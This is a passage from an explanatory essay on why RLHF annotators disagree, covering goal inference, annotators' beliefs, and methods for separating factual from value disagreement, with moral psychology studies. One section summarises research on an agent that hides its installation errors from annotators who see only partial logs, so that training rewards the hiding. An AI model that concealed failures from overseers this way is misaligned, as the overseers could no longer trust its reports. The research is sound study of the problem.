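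Their first theorem is that any behavior is compatible with any goals, because there is always a planner that ignores the goals and outputs the observed behavior. An observer who knew nothing about the planner could therefore be badly wrong about the person's goals. Whatever the observer did on the person's behalf, some goals compatible with the behavior would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

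A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and show that three silly explanations are always about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants exactly to do whatever they do in each situation, and does it.
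- The person wants the opposite and always picks the worst option for getting it.

They also show that reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation of the same choices that is about as simple. For example, an annotator who rejects crash diets might care about users and judge well, or might want users to come to harm but reliably pick the response less likely to cause it.

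These results assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and how the environment works. They put no limits on the planner, and they require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, because human biases are intricate, but they don't prove it.

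People constantly attribute goals to one another and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behavior alone. Developers can make such assumptions too, and can reasonably suppose that few annotators are trying to hurt users and failing. But this rules out only the perverse explanations. Assuming rationality doesn't help distinguish Annotators 2 and 5, because both are entirely rational.

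### Goals and expectations in longer records

Choices can reveal more under stronger assumptions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers people who compare two records of what an AI agent did, each a sequence of states and actions, such as part of a chess game. In the usual model, people add up the rewards within each record. But someone who only cares about winning may prefer a record in which the agent captures the queen, because they expect the capture to lead to a win.

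Their model adds a term for such expectations. The score of a record that ends in state s_T is its "bootstrapped return":

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward for each step that the person sees, and V is the reward the person expects, rightly or wrongly, after the record ends. The probability of choosing one record over another follows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to these scores. If two records end in the same state, V cancels out and the choice depends only on r, so the data can separate r from V.

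The theorem holds under two conditions. First, some reward function must express the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, the person must imagine the future unfolding in one consistent way from wherever a record stops, and prefer one record to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. In that imagined future, the effect of the starting point must also fade with time. Then some pair of r and V fits the person's choices, and in any pair that fits, r expresses their true preferences, even if their expectations are wrong.

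Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger values of V slowed learning, and comparing records that ended in the same place sped it up.

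Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show what can happen when a learner ignores expectations. If people compare single steps by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes that only r matters, the learned reward is V. The learner then treats a state that is only useful for reaching a goal as good in itself. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step spent in the state before it loses 1 point, and each new attempt takes about 100 steps to set up. Going on to the goal earns about half a point per step on average. But if the learned reward gives the state before the goal 2.5 points, the agent maximizes that reward by staying there forever, even though it actually loses a point every step.

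It's unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. The simulated people chose exactly according to the model, but real annotators may not. Marklund and Van Roy show that their method can fail if people instead compare each action with the best available one and are wrong about the environment. The model also assumes that rewards depend on states that the person has observed.

An annotator who compares two chatbot responses usually sees only the text. Different responses leave the conversation in different states, so V doesn't cancel, and the data show only the sum of r and V for each response. In the crash diet example, any harm comes after the text ends, so it falls under V, which combines the annotator's weight on harm with their beliefs about the danger and the user. The method could work better if annotators saw records that continued until the user had recovered or fallen ill.

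### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Annotators may also hold different beliefs about the AI itself. A careful driver and a clumsy one shouldn't take the same road along a cliff, so someone who compares two driving records has a reason to consider how well the car will drive after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, put this into a formula. Let A_belief(s, a) be how much better action a is in state s than what the annotator expects the agent to do there, assuming that the agent goes on to behave as the annotator expects. Then

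P(record 1 preferred to record 2) = exp(α × S₁) / [exp(α × S₁) + exp(α × S₂)]

where S is the sum of γᵗ × A_belief(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps of a record. The number γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less, and α measures how consistently the annotator picks the record with the higher score. Annotators with the same goals can choose differently under this formula because they expect different things of the agent. In a simplified setting without random errors, Dandekar and colleagues prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ costs the trained agent at most δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times δ if γ is 0.9.

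They then ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated annotators could be wrong about how often it did. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

| Rate the annotators assumed | True rate 0.0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
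| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

All the annotators wanted the same thing, so the differences within each column come from their beliefs. The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception is a true rate of 0.1, where annotators who assumed a flawless agent produced a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for those who assumed the correct rate. Annotators who underestimated the noise tended to send the agent along the cliffs, which is a good route only for an agent that rarely slips.

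Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's beliefs about an AI affect their choices. In the study, 259 people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video.

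People who saw the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good driving).

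The researchers filtered the data heavily. After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers dropped eight at random to get 46 in each group. They analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence. The videos may have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences, so this last filter could have distorted the comparison.

The study also can't fully separate belief from value. A crash video may lower people's opinion of the car, but it may also make crashes more vivid, so that people care more about avoiding them. Participants' written comments about the car's skills favor the first explanation, because GPT-4 rated those from the crash group as expressing more concern about safety. But the study didn't measure how much people cared about crashes, so both effects could be present.

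### Annotators who see only part of what happened

As AI agents do longer tasks, annotators often see a summary or log instead of everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. An annotator who sees a log without errors has to guess whether a step failed silently or the agent never tried it. Two annotators with the same goals can disagree because they guess differently. If annotators are too charitable, ordinary training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

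In Lang and colleagues' model, the annotator assigns a probability to each history that could have produced the log, and scores the log by the average value of those histories. Even if a learner knew these probabilities exactly and had unlimited comparisons, the annotator's values might stay ambiguous. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and an annotator thinks the two cases equally likely. If the annotator scores this log 2, the two cases could be worth 2 each, or 4 and 0, or 0 and 4. Other comparisons sometimes resolve this ambiguity, but not always.

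In three of four small simulations, a learner that accounted for what the annotator couldn't see found the best behavior. Ordinary training failed in all four. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the values would remain ambiguous in that simulation.

No one can hold a complete history in mind, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models people's beliefs about particular features of what happened. It describes "complete" belief models, for which no ambiguity remains, but it assumes that the learner already knows how people form their beliefs. For real annotators, a developer would have to estimate this, and could mistake an error in the estimate for a difference in values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes how such errors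 affect the learned reward. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors about values, if there was no ambiguity to begin with.

### Why finding groups doesn't reveal causes

Some training methods look for groups of annotators with different preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) mentions several that drop the assumption of a single reward, including MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to account for different groups. These methods can show that a minority consistently prefers refusals, which pooled training would miss.

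But like the models described earlier that learn a string of numbers for each annotator, they can't separate people who choose alike. Annotators 2 and 5 would always end up in the same group. Adding annotators' age or education would give more information about who is in the group, but older annotators could differ from younger ones in their beliefs, their values or both. Hidden-context training, which allows for unobserved influences on choices, has the same limitation.

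Choices alone may not even show how much people disagree. In a distributional reward model, if the reward gap between two responses has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 84% of choices favor the first response. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gives the same figure. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that adding two reference points, or anchors, resolves this ambiguity. Labels such as "tie" and "significantly better" can also help set the scale.

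### Data that would identify the cause

It helps to also observe choices made with different information. New evidence should change what people believe without changing what they care about, as *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) notes. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves that researchers can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if they observe how often people choose each option under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One level is enough if they know how reliable the information is.

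Suppose that annotators 2 and 5 read a reassuring report about the crash diet, and that such a report is three times as likely to appear if the plan is safe as if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, annotator 2's estimate of the probability that the plan is dangerous falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, so the expected harm is 0.57 and annotator 2 still votes for B. Annotator 5's estimate falls from 0.4 to about 0.18, so the expected harm is 0.36 and annotator 5 switches to A. Their choices now differ because updating on evidence doesn't preserve the two-to-one ratio between their estimates.

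This is the reverse of what happened when both became fully convinced that the chance was 0.3, where annotator 2 switched and annotator 5 didn't. So researchers can't assume that anyone who changes their vote had a factual disagreement and anyone who doesn't has different values. They need to know how strong the evidence was, and whether annotators trusted it and updated sensibly.

Asking annotators what they believe is more direct. If annotator 2 reports a 0.8 chance of danger and annotator 5 reports 0.4, their identical choices imply weights of 20 and 40, as long as they also agree about the effect of reading the plan. This method depends on accurate answers, and getting them is a problem of survey design.

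Tsakas proposes a less direct method for cases where people's stakes distort their bets. Suppose the paralyzed man enters a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he recovered, she has no reason to care which one he got, so she should bet honestly on that question. Say her bets put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and 30% if he didn't. For these to average out to 50%, she must think he has a two-thirds chance of recovering. Researchers would have to find a suitable side question for each belief, which seems impractical for large preference datasets.

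Known outcomes can also separate beliefs from values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves. The researchers assumed that the players wanted to win, so they could infer these beliefs from the players' choices, given some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs. Annotators have no such agreed goal, but researchers can do the reverse and study their values by telling them the outcomes. They might tell annotators that a user read response A, followed the diet and fainted, while a similar user read response B and didn't diet at all. Beliefs about danger and about what users will do should then matter much less, and the remaining disagreement should mostly concern how bad fainting is compared with being refused. But some annotators might judge whether the response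 was reasonable when the model gave it, and for them the original probabilities would still matter.

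## How can annotators be asked about facts, means and ends separately?

Developers can't tell from votes alone how much of a disagreement comes from beliefs and how much from values. To find out, they have to ask annotators for something besides a vote. Most of the available methods come from other fields, the oldest from disputes over public policy.

### Different questions for different people

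In 1974, the police department in Denver, Colorado, decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets because they too often failed to stop people from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, arguing that it would flatten on impact, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

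Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman intervened. The two thought that by arguing over particular bullets, everyone was mixing up what a bullet should accomplish with what each bullet does. They first asked policy makers only which effects mattered, and got three: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Combining the ratings with weights amounts to a formula like this:

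score = w₁ × stopping effectiveness − w₂ × risk of serious injury − w₃ × risk to bystanders

The experts supply the ratings, and the weights express values. Hammond and Adelman set the three weights equal and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one, with less risk of injury and less danger to bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it.

This case was easier than most because the new bullet beat the old one on all three dimensions. Any positive weights would have favored the change, so people could accept it while still disagreeing about how much each effect mattered. The weights affected only the choice among possible replacements, and even there their influence was limited, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Someone who cared only about bystanders would have ranked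 the bullets in nearly the same order as someone who cared only about the person shot. Equal weights are also a value judgment, even if they look neutral, and what they mean depends on the scales the experts use.

Adelman later distinguished value judgments and factual judgments from evaluative judgments, which combine the two into a decision. A vote on a preference pair is an evaluative judgment, so Adelman would advise collecting the factual and value judgments separately and combining them with a formula. For the crash diet, a dietitian could estimate the chance that the plan is dangerous, a researcher who studies users could estimate what users do after reading each response, and members of the public could decide how much weight to give harm.

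The weak point is the estimate of what users do after a chatbot refuses them. Ballistics experts can fire a bullet and measure the result, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how users respond. If developers simply appoint someone to make this estimate, they will be treating that person's guess as a fact.

### Getting opponents to make testable claims

In the 1970s, some scientists proposed a "science court" for technical controversies. Experts from opposing sides would argue about the facts in front of scientifically trained judges, and others would make the policy decision. Before the hearing, a referee would collect factual claims from each side, find out which ones both accepted, and help the two sides reword the rest so that evidence could settle them.

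The sociologist Allan Mazur tested whether anyone could do the referee's job. Mazur, Marino and Becker argued in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* that practical decisions usually contain pairs of questions, one about facts and one about values. For a nuclear power plant, one question is how many cancers a year it will cause, and the other is how many cancers a year people should accept in exchange for the electricity.

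The test concerned a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker were the main scientific critics of the lines and became Mazur's co-authors only afterward. Mazur asked them for a list of factual claims and sent it to four experts on the other side. In their first list, Marino and Becker claimed that the lines' electric and magnetic fields can cause, and are likely to cause, biological effects in people, and that nobody can show such effects to be harmless. Most of the four experts called this untestable. They could refute "can cause" only by proving that the fields cannot have any effect, and the list gave no cutoff for "likely".

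Marino and Becker then claimed that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, bodily functioning and behavior, and listed measurements such as blood pressure and reaction time. Two experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it nearly impossible to judge, partly because the critics could always propose another measurement if the listed ones showed no difference. The fourth didn't comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought one of the experts considered biological effects impossible, but that expert told Mazur otherwise. The two sides had had almost no direct contact in three years of public dispute.

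The experts who supported the lines roughly agreed with their opponents on what was in dispute, then refused to debate it. One feared that a science court would make Marino's arguments look more credible than they were. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, but that a fair report on the facts could still help people who hadn't yet taken a side.

Annotators usually have less at stake than these experts, but developers can easily ask them questions with the same flaws as those in the first list. Almost everyone would agree that a crash diet "could harm someone", including people who think it very safe. A better question would be how many of 100 healthy adults would faint if they followed the diet for two weeks. People with different beliefs would give different numbers, and a study could show who was closer. An annotator might still exaggerate the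 number to justify a vote, so asking for the estimate before showing the two responses would help.

### Sorting the reasons people write

Annotators can also explain their choices in their own words, and researchers can sort the explanations afterward. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, did this for natural language inference, a task in which people read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted explanations into eight categories, six for explanations based on the text (for example, that the first sentence doesn't mention something) and two for explanations based on knowledge about the world.

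Hong and colleagues used two existing datasets. LiveNLI has 1,404 explanations for 122 items, and VariErr has 1,933 for 500 items. One trained annotator sorted all the explanations, and a second independently sorted 100 from each dataset. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr. Both are well above the agreement Zhang and colleagues reached when they inferred causes of disagreement from the responses alone. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but classifying a stated reason is probably easier than guessing an unstated one.

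The next table shows how much four annotators from each dataset overlapped in the kinds of reasons they used. A score of 1 means that all four used the same categories.

| How the four labels split | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Three different labels | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In LiveNLI, annotators who agreed on the label gave only slightly more similar kinds of reasons than annotators who split evenly. People often chose the same label for different reasons. In another example, two annotators both noted that the first sentence didn't mention something, but one called this a contradiction and the other called it neutral.

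Individual annotators also favored different kinds of reasons. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. Hong and colleagues interpret such differences as different reasoning strategies. But they may partly reflect writing habits, since people with the same reason in mind can mention different parts of it. A written reason is therefore weaker evidence of why someone chose a label than it seems.

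In preference data, many natural reasons also don't fit a single category. An annotator who writes "B is safer" may be thinking of how dangerous the diet is, what users will do, or how much safety matters.

In VariErr, annotators explained their labels and then, in a second round, judged whether the explanations were valid. This produced 7,732 judgments, four for each explanation. Developers could adapt the second round to preference pairs by giving annotators three options for each reason that someone else had written: "false", "true but not important enough to change my vote", or "true and important enough to change it". Suppose annotator 2 writes that the diet has too few calories to be safe. If annotator 1 answers "false", they disagree about a fact. If annotator 1 answers "true but not important enough", as Stevenson's union did when told how low wages used to be, the disagreement is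 more likely about values. Annotators could also judge their own earlier reasons without being told whose they were. A person who rejects their own reason probably made a slip or never had a firm view.

### Annotators who sort their own disagreements

Researchers can also show annotators each other's answers and ask them why they differ. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) did this for a dataset of Reddit comments about major news events. Three annotators judged each comment and, if they thought it implied something toxic, answered questions about what it implied and about whom.

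For the study of disagreements, the annotators first went back over their own answers, now with the others' answers in view, and corrected any errors. They also put each disagreement into one of five categories, and then settled on a final category partly by majority vote and partly by discussion:

- **Error:** at least one annotator had made a mistake.
- **Orthogonal:** the answers differed, but all of them were correct.
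- **Conditional:** the disagreement followed from an earlier one.
- **Subjective:** the annotators had different perspectives.
- **Disjunct:** none of the other categories fit.

One orthogonal disagreement was over a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The comment discussed whether God was punishing the country and accused President Erdogan of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, and another that Erdogan had behaved badly. Both were right about the comment but had picked different parts of it.

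All three annotators originally gave the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After Schouten and colleagues corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, and no more than 9% on any question was purely disjunct.

These figures come from only 47 of the 499 English comments, because the work was slow. The researchers chose comments that the annotators had already agreed had a toxic implication, so the sample leaves out disputes about whether a comment was toxic at all. People who see that their colleagues answered differently may also be quick to call their own answer a mistake, or to call everyone correct to avoid conflict.

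The categories also don't match facts, means and ends. In ToxiREX, "subjective" usually meant that annotators had interpreted a comment differently, though the word suggests a difference in values. In one case, they disagreed over whether a comment attacked the Republican Party or only its far-right Trump supporters. In preference data, that kind of disagreement would count as underspecification.

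"Orthogonal" would change its meaning for preference pairs too. In ToxiREX, two people who accept each other's answers no longer disagree. But annotators who compare two responses have to pick one. Suppose they all accept that response A respects the user's choice more and that response B carries less risk, and they agree on how much less. If they still vote differently, they must be weighing choice and risk differently, so their disagreement is terminal. The same check could therefore be useful for preference pairs if developers treated mutual acceptance of reasons as a sign of conflicting weights instead of removing those pairs as false alarms.

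### Interviews about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to collect people's ends directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and intimate. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship, while being open is just a practical requirement.

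The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another was from the parent of a boy who refuses to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how a chatbot should respond. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when the person had acted on it. It also checked whether each criterion mattered in itself before writing a "values card", which the participant could edit. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

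To compare the cards, participants then read short stories that GPT-4 had written about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows leading back to where they started. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages, which ranks a value higher if the values it improves on also rank highly.

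The process took about 15 minutes. Afterward, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered their own value's place in the graph fair. But people could feel well represented even if the interview didn't separate their ends from their beliefs about means. For example, one card from the abortion interviews includes helping the person find wiser people who can give her perspective. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as non-instrumental, but a participant could easily want it because they think it would help her make a better decision.

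Some of the agreement may also come from GPT-4's stories, which the researchers designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story may sway participants. In another test, participants were as likely to endorse values from other scenarios (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are vague enough to suit any situation.

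In the crash diet example, the interviews wouldn't show why annotators 1 and 4 disagree. Both care about the user's freedom and health, so they might produce the same cards and endorse the same arrows. They disagree because annotator 4 puts five times as much weight on harm, and the cards don't record weights. The interviews also don't collect beliefs about the diet or its users, so they wouldn't be enough to predict how either annotator would vote.

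### Conditional questions

The most direct method is to ask annotators how they would vote if certain facts were settled. But asking those who picked response B whether they would still prefer it if the diet were safe doesn't separate factual from terminal disagreement. If the diet were safe, all four annotators would prefer A, including annotator 4, because even a very large weight on harm makes no difference when there is no harm. The question can only identify people who object to A for some other reason, such as its length.

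The annotators need to assume the same nonzero risk. Here is a short questionnaire that uses annotator 1's beliefs as the common assumptions, with the answers the four annotators would give.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | A | B | B | B |
| Suppose there is a 20% chance that the plan is dangerous. Which is better? | A | A | B | B |
| Suppose instead that 10% of users who read A follow the plan dangerously, and 5% of those who read B do. Which is better? | A | B | A | B |
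| Suppose both of these are true. Which is better? | A | A | A | B |

Each annotator gives a different set of answers. Annotator 2 switches to A after learning the risk, annotator 3 switches after learning what users do, and annotator 4 never switches. Someone who differed from annotator 1 in both beliefs might choose A only in the last row.

Developers would also have to say who is asking, for example a healthy adult of 30, so that no annotator pictures a teenager. They should offer a "no opinion" option and put the questions to every annotator, since even those who vote the same way may have different beliefs.

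The assumed risk has to be at a level where the weights matter. If the table used an 80% chance of danger, all four annotators would choose B in the last row, and the questionnaire would reveal nothing about their values. Under the assumptions in the table, the expected extra harm is the annotator's weight × 0.2 × 0.05, which exceeds the 0.5 points for respecting the user's choice if the weight is above 50. Changing the risk moves this cutoff:

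| Assumed chance of danger | Weight above which an annotator picks B | Weight of 20 | Weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | A | A |
| 20% | 50 | A | B |
| 40% | 25 | A | B |
| 80% | 12.5 | B | B |

The answers show that one weight lies between 12.5 and 25 and the other between 50 and 200. More questions would narrow these ranges and distinguish annotators 2 and 5, who have different weights but always vote alike.

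Some real annotators won't accept the supposition, because they are sure that crash diets are dangerous even when told to assume otherwise. If annotator 2 ignored the assumed 20% and kept believing 80%, they would answer B every time, as annotator 4 does, and their belief about the danger would be mistaken for a difference in values. Asking annotators afterward how dangerous they think the plan really is, and how easy they found it to imagine otherwise, would catch some of these cases.

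Annotators also make careless mistakes. If they have a 10% chance of slipping on each of the four questions, about a third of them will give at least one wrong answer. In this example, a single slip can't turn one of the four sets of answers into another, because any two sets differ in at least two answers. But it can make annotator 2 look like someone with two unusual beliefs. Four questions also take much longer than one, so it makes sense to ask them only about pairs that annotators disagree about and whose outcome matters.

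### Words that carry values

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can separate facts from values this neatly. One objection is that words such as "harmful" and "dangerous" describe and evaluate at the same time. Suppose two annotators both think that three in 100 people who follow a diet will faint, but only one of them calls the diet dangerous. A question about whether the diet is dangerous would record a factual disagreement, although both annotators expect the same thing to happen.

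Asking about fainting removes this confusion, since the two annotators would give the same number. But choosing which outcomes to ask about depends on values. A developer who asks about fainting, but not about eating disorders or the shame of regaining weight, has already decided what counts as harm. Asking about every possible effect isn't feasible, as the power-line experts pointed out.

The other objection is that values affect how much evidence is enough. Mazur, Marino and Becker describe a study of radiation and cancer with a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. By convention, the researchers can't reject the hypothesis that radiation has no effect, even though the result suggests that it does. Where to put the cutoff depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse, which is a value judgment. Hammond made a similar point in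 a 1996 book. As Dhami and Mumpower explain, Hammond thought that uncertain yes-or-no decisions always risk both kinds of error, and that each error favors one group over another.

One reply is that experts can report a probability instead of a verdict and let other people decide what to do about it. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, argues that people fail to separate fact from value partly because they don't use explicit methods to handle uncertainty. But reporting probabilities only partly solves the problem, because experts must first decide which studies to trust and how to classify borderline cases, and their values can influence those decisions too.

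Mazur and his co-authors reply that it is enough to remove the blatant value judgments. Values that everyone shares, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision, can stay mixed in with the facts.

We can test this reply on the crash diet. Suppose a panel of dietitians could defend any figure between 15% and 40% for the chance that the plan is dangerous, depending on how cautiously they read the evidence. If all four annotators accept the panel's figure and the common assumptions about users, annotators 1, 2 and 3 prefer A and annotator 4 prefers B anywhere in that range, so the dietitians' values can change the estimate without changing any votes. If the range went up to 60%, a cautious panel's estimate could pass 50%, the point at which people with a weight of 20 switch to B, and the 3–1 vote for A would become a unanimous vote for B. So the rough split works here if the defensible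 estimates all fall on the same side of 50%, which developers can check by asking the panel for a range.

Annotators' values can also influence their beliefs. For example, an annotator with a weight of 40 on harm might estimate the danger at 20% if they were calm, but worry raises their estimate to 40%. They vote for B, then switch to A when told to suppose the danger is 20%. The questionnaire would classify this as a factual disagreement. That classification correctly predicts how better information would change the vote, but it is misleading about why the annotator held the belief. The prediction is probably more useful than the explanation for training a model.

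Facts, means and ends are hardest to separate when annotators object to tone. If some annotators call a reply condescending, a developer can ask them how many of 100 readers would feel talked down to, and could check the answer with a survey. But an annotator may think a reply is condescending even if no reader would mind it, and a question about readers doesn't capture that view.

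## How much moral and policy disagreement rests on different factual beliefs?

Asking people about facts and values separately is most useful if a good share of their disagreements are about facts. Psychologists have argued about the size of that share since at least the 1980s. Some think nearly everyone has the same basic moral concerns, above all about harm, and that people reach different verdicts because they believe different things about the world. They would expect mostly factual and instrumental disagreement. Others think people differ in the concerns themselves, and would expect a lot of terminal disagreement.

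### Shared concerns and different assumptions

Two parents may agree that it is wrong to hurt a child for no good reason but still disagree about spanking, because one thinks it teaches children to behave and the other thinks it only teaches them to hide things.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel called beliefs of this kind "informational assumptions". In *Judging social issues*, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) used them to explain why students disagreed about issues such as abortion and pornography. Students' verdicts on abortion, for example, tended to vary with whether they believed a fetus is already a human life. In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, Wainryb (1991) examined the role of these assumptions more directly. If someone's verdict depends on an assumption they come to think is false, they should change the verdict but keep the moral principle behind it.

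Such assumptions can concern any part of a harmful act. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues (2026) distinguish beliefs about who can intend harm, what can cause it and who can suffer it. Someone who believes in witchcraft may see a curse as attempted murder, while a skeptic sees only an insult.

It isn't always clear whether people disagree because they make different assumptions or because they hold different values. Nisan and Koriat (1989) describe an earlier study in which Israeli children divided rewards with a partner. City children gave more to whoever had produced more, while children from kibbutzim, which are collective communities, tended to split the rewards equally. The children's explanations suggested that the two groups had the same principles but interpreted the situation differently. But equality is a central norm on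 a kibbutz, as Nisan and Koriat also mention, so it is just as plausible that the kibbutz children cared more about equality.

### Different concerns

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed the main rival account, moral foundations theory. They hold that people are born prepared to develop several distinct moral concerns, and that cultures and political groups build on some more than others. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals rely mostly on the first two, while conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do. Two people could agree that burning a flag hurts nobody and still disagree about whether it is wrong, because only one of them objects to disloyalty in itself.

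A simple formula shows how the two accounts differ:

wrongness of an act = w₁ × harm + w₂ × unfairness + w₃ × disloyalty + …

According to Turiel, people disagree mostly because they differ on how much harm or unfairness an act involves. Moral foundations theory attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how heavily people weigh different moral concerns.

Researchers measure the weights with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral thinking and how much they agree with certain statements, for example that compassion for those who suffer is the most crucial virtue. Womick and colleagues, critics of the theory, gave a 20-item version to an online sample of Americans. Among the 871 people they analyzed, conservatism correlated at −0.32 with the score for care and fairness, and at 0.56 with the score for loyalty,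 authority and purity. Political orientation and these last three "conservative" concerns therefore share about 31% of their variation, which is a strong relationship for survey answers.

Womick and colleagues don't dispute that the answers differ, but they object that the theory uses moral judgments to explain moral judgments. It measures concern for purity with questions about sex and religion, then uses that concern to explain why people condemn certain acts involving sex and religion. They also cite research showing that the loyalty questions lean conservative because they ask, for example, about loyalty to preachers but not to union leaders.

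Some of this criticism is fair, but measuring directly what people value requires asking them about their values. A person's general view of loyalty can usefully predict their view of a particular act, even though both are moral views. People's concerns may also differ even if the questionnaire explains little.

### Who seems vulnerable

Womick and colleagues' proposal concerns "assumptions of vulnerability", beliefs about who or what is especially susceptible to harm, mistreatment and victimization. Their published research comprises 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Participants rated each person, group or thing on separate five-point scales for harm, mistreatment and victimization, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

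In one study, 381 Americans rated the vulnerability of 20 such targets, including babies, frogs, corporations, dictators and God. They also rated how immoral it would be to hurt each target and how much moral protection it deserved. People who considered a target more vulnerable also showed more moral concern for it. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived vulnerability went with an increase of 0.48 standard deviations in moral concern (β = 0.48). This relationship didn't differ detectably between liberals and conservatives. In terms of the formula, both groups seem to turn perceived vulnerability into moral concern at about the same rate, as we would expect if they share a concern about harm.

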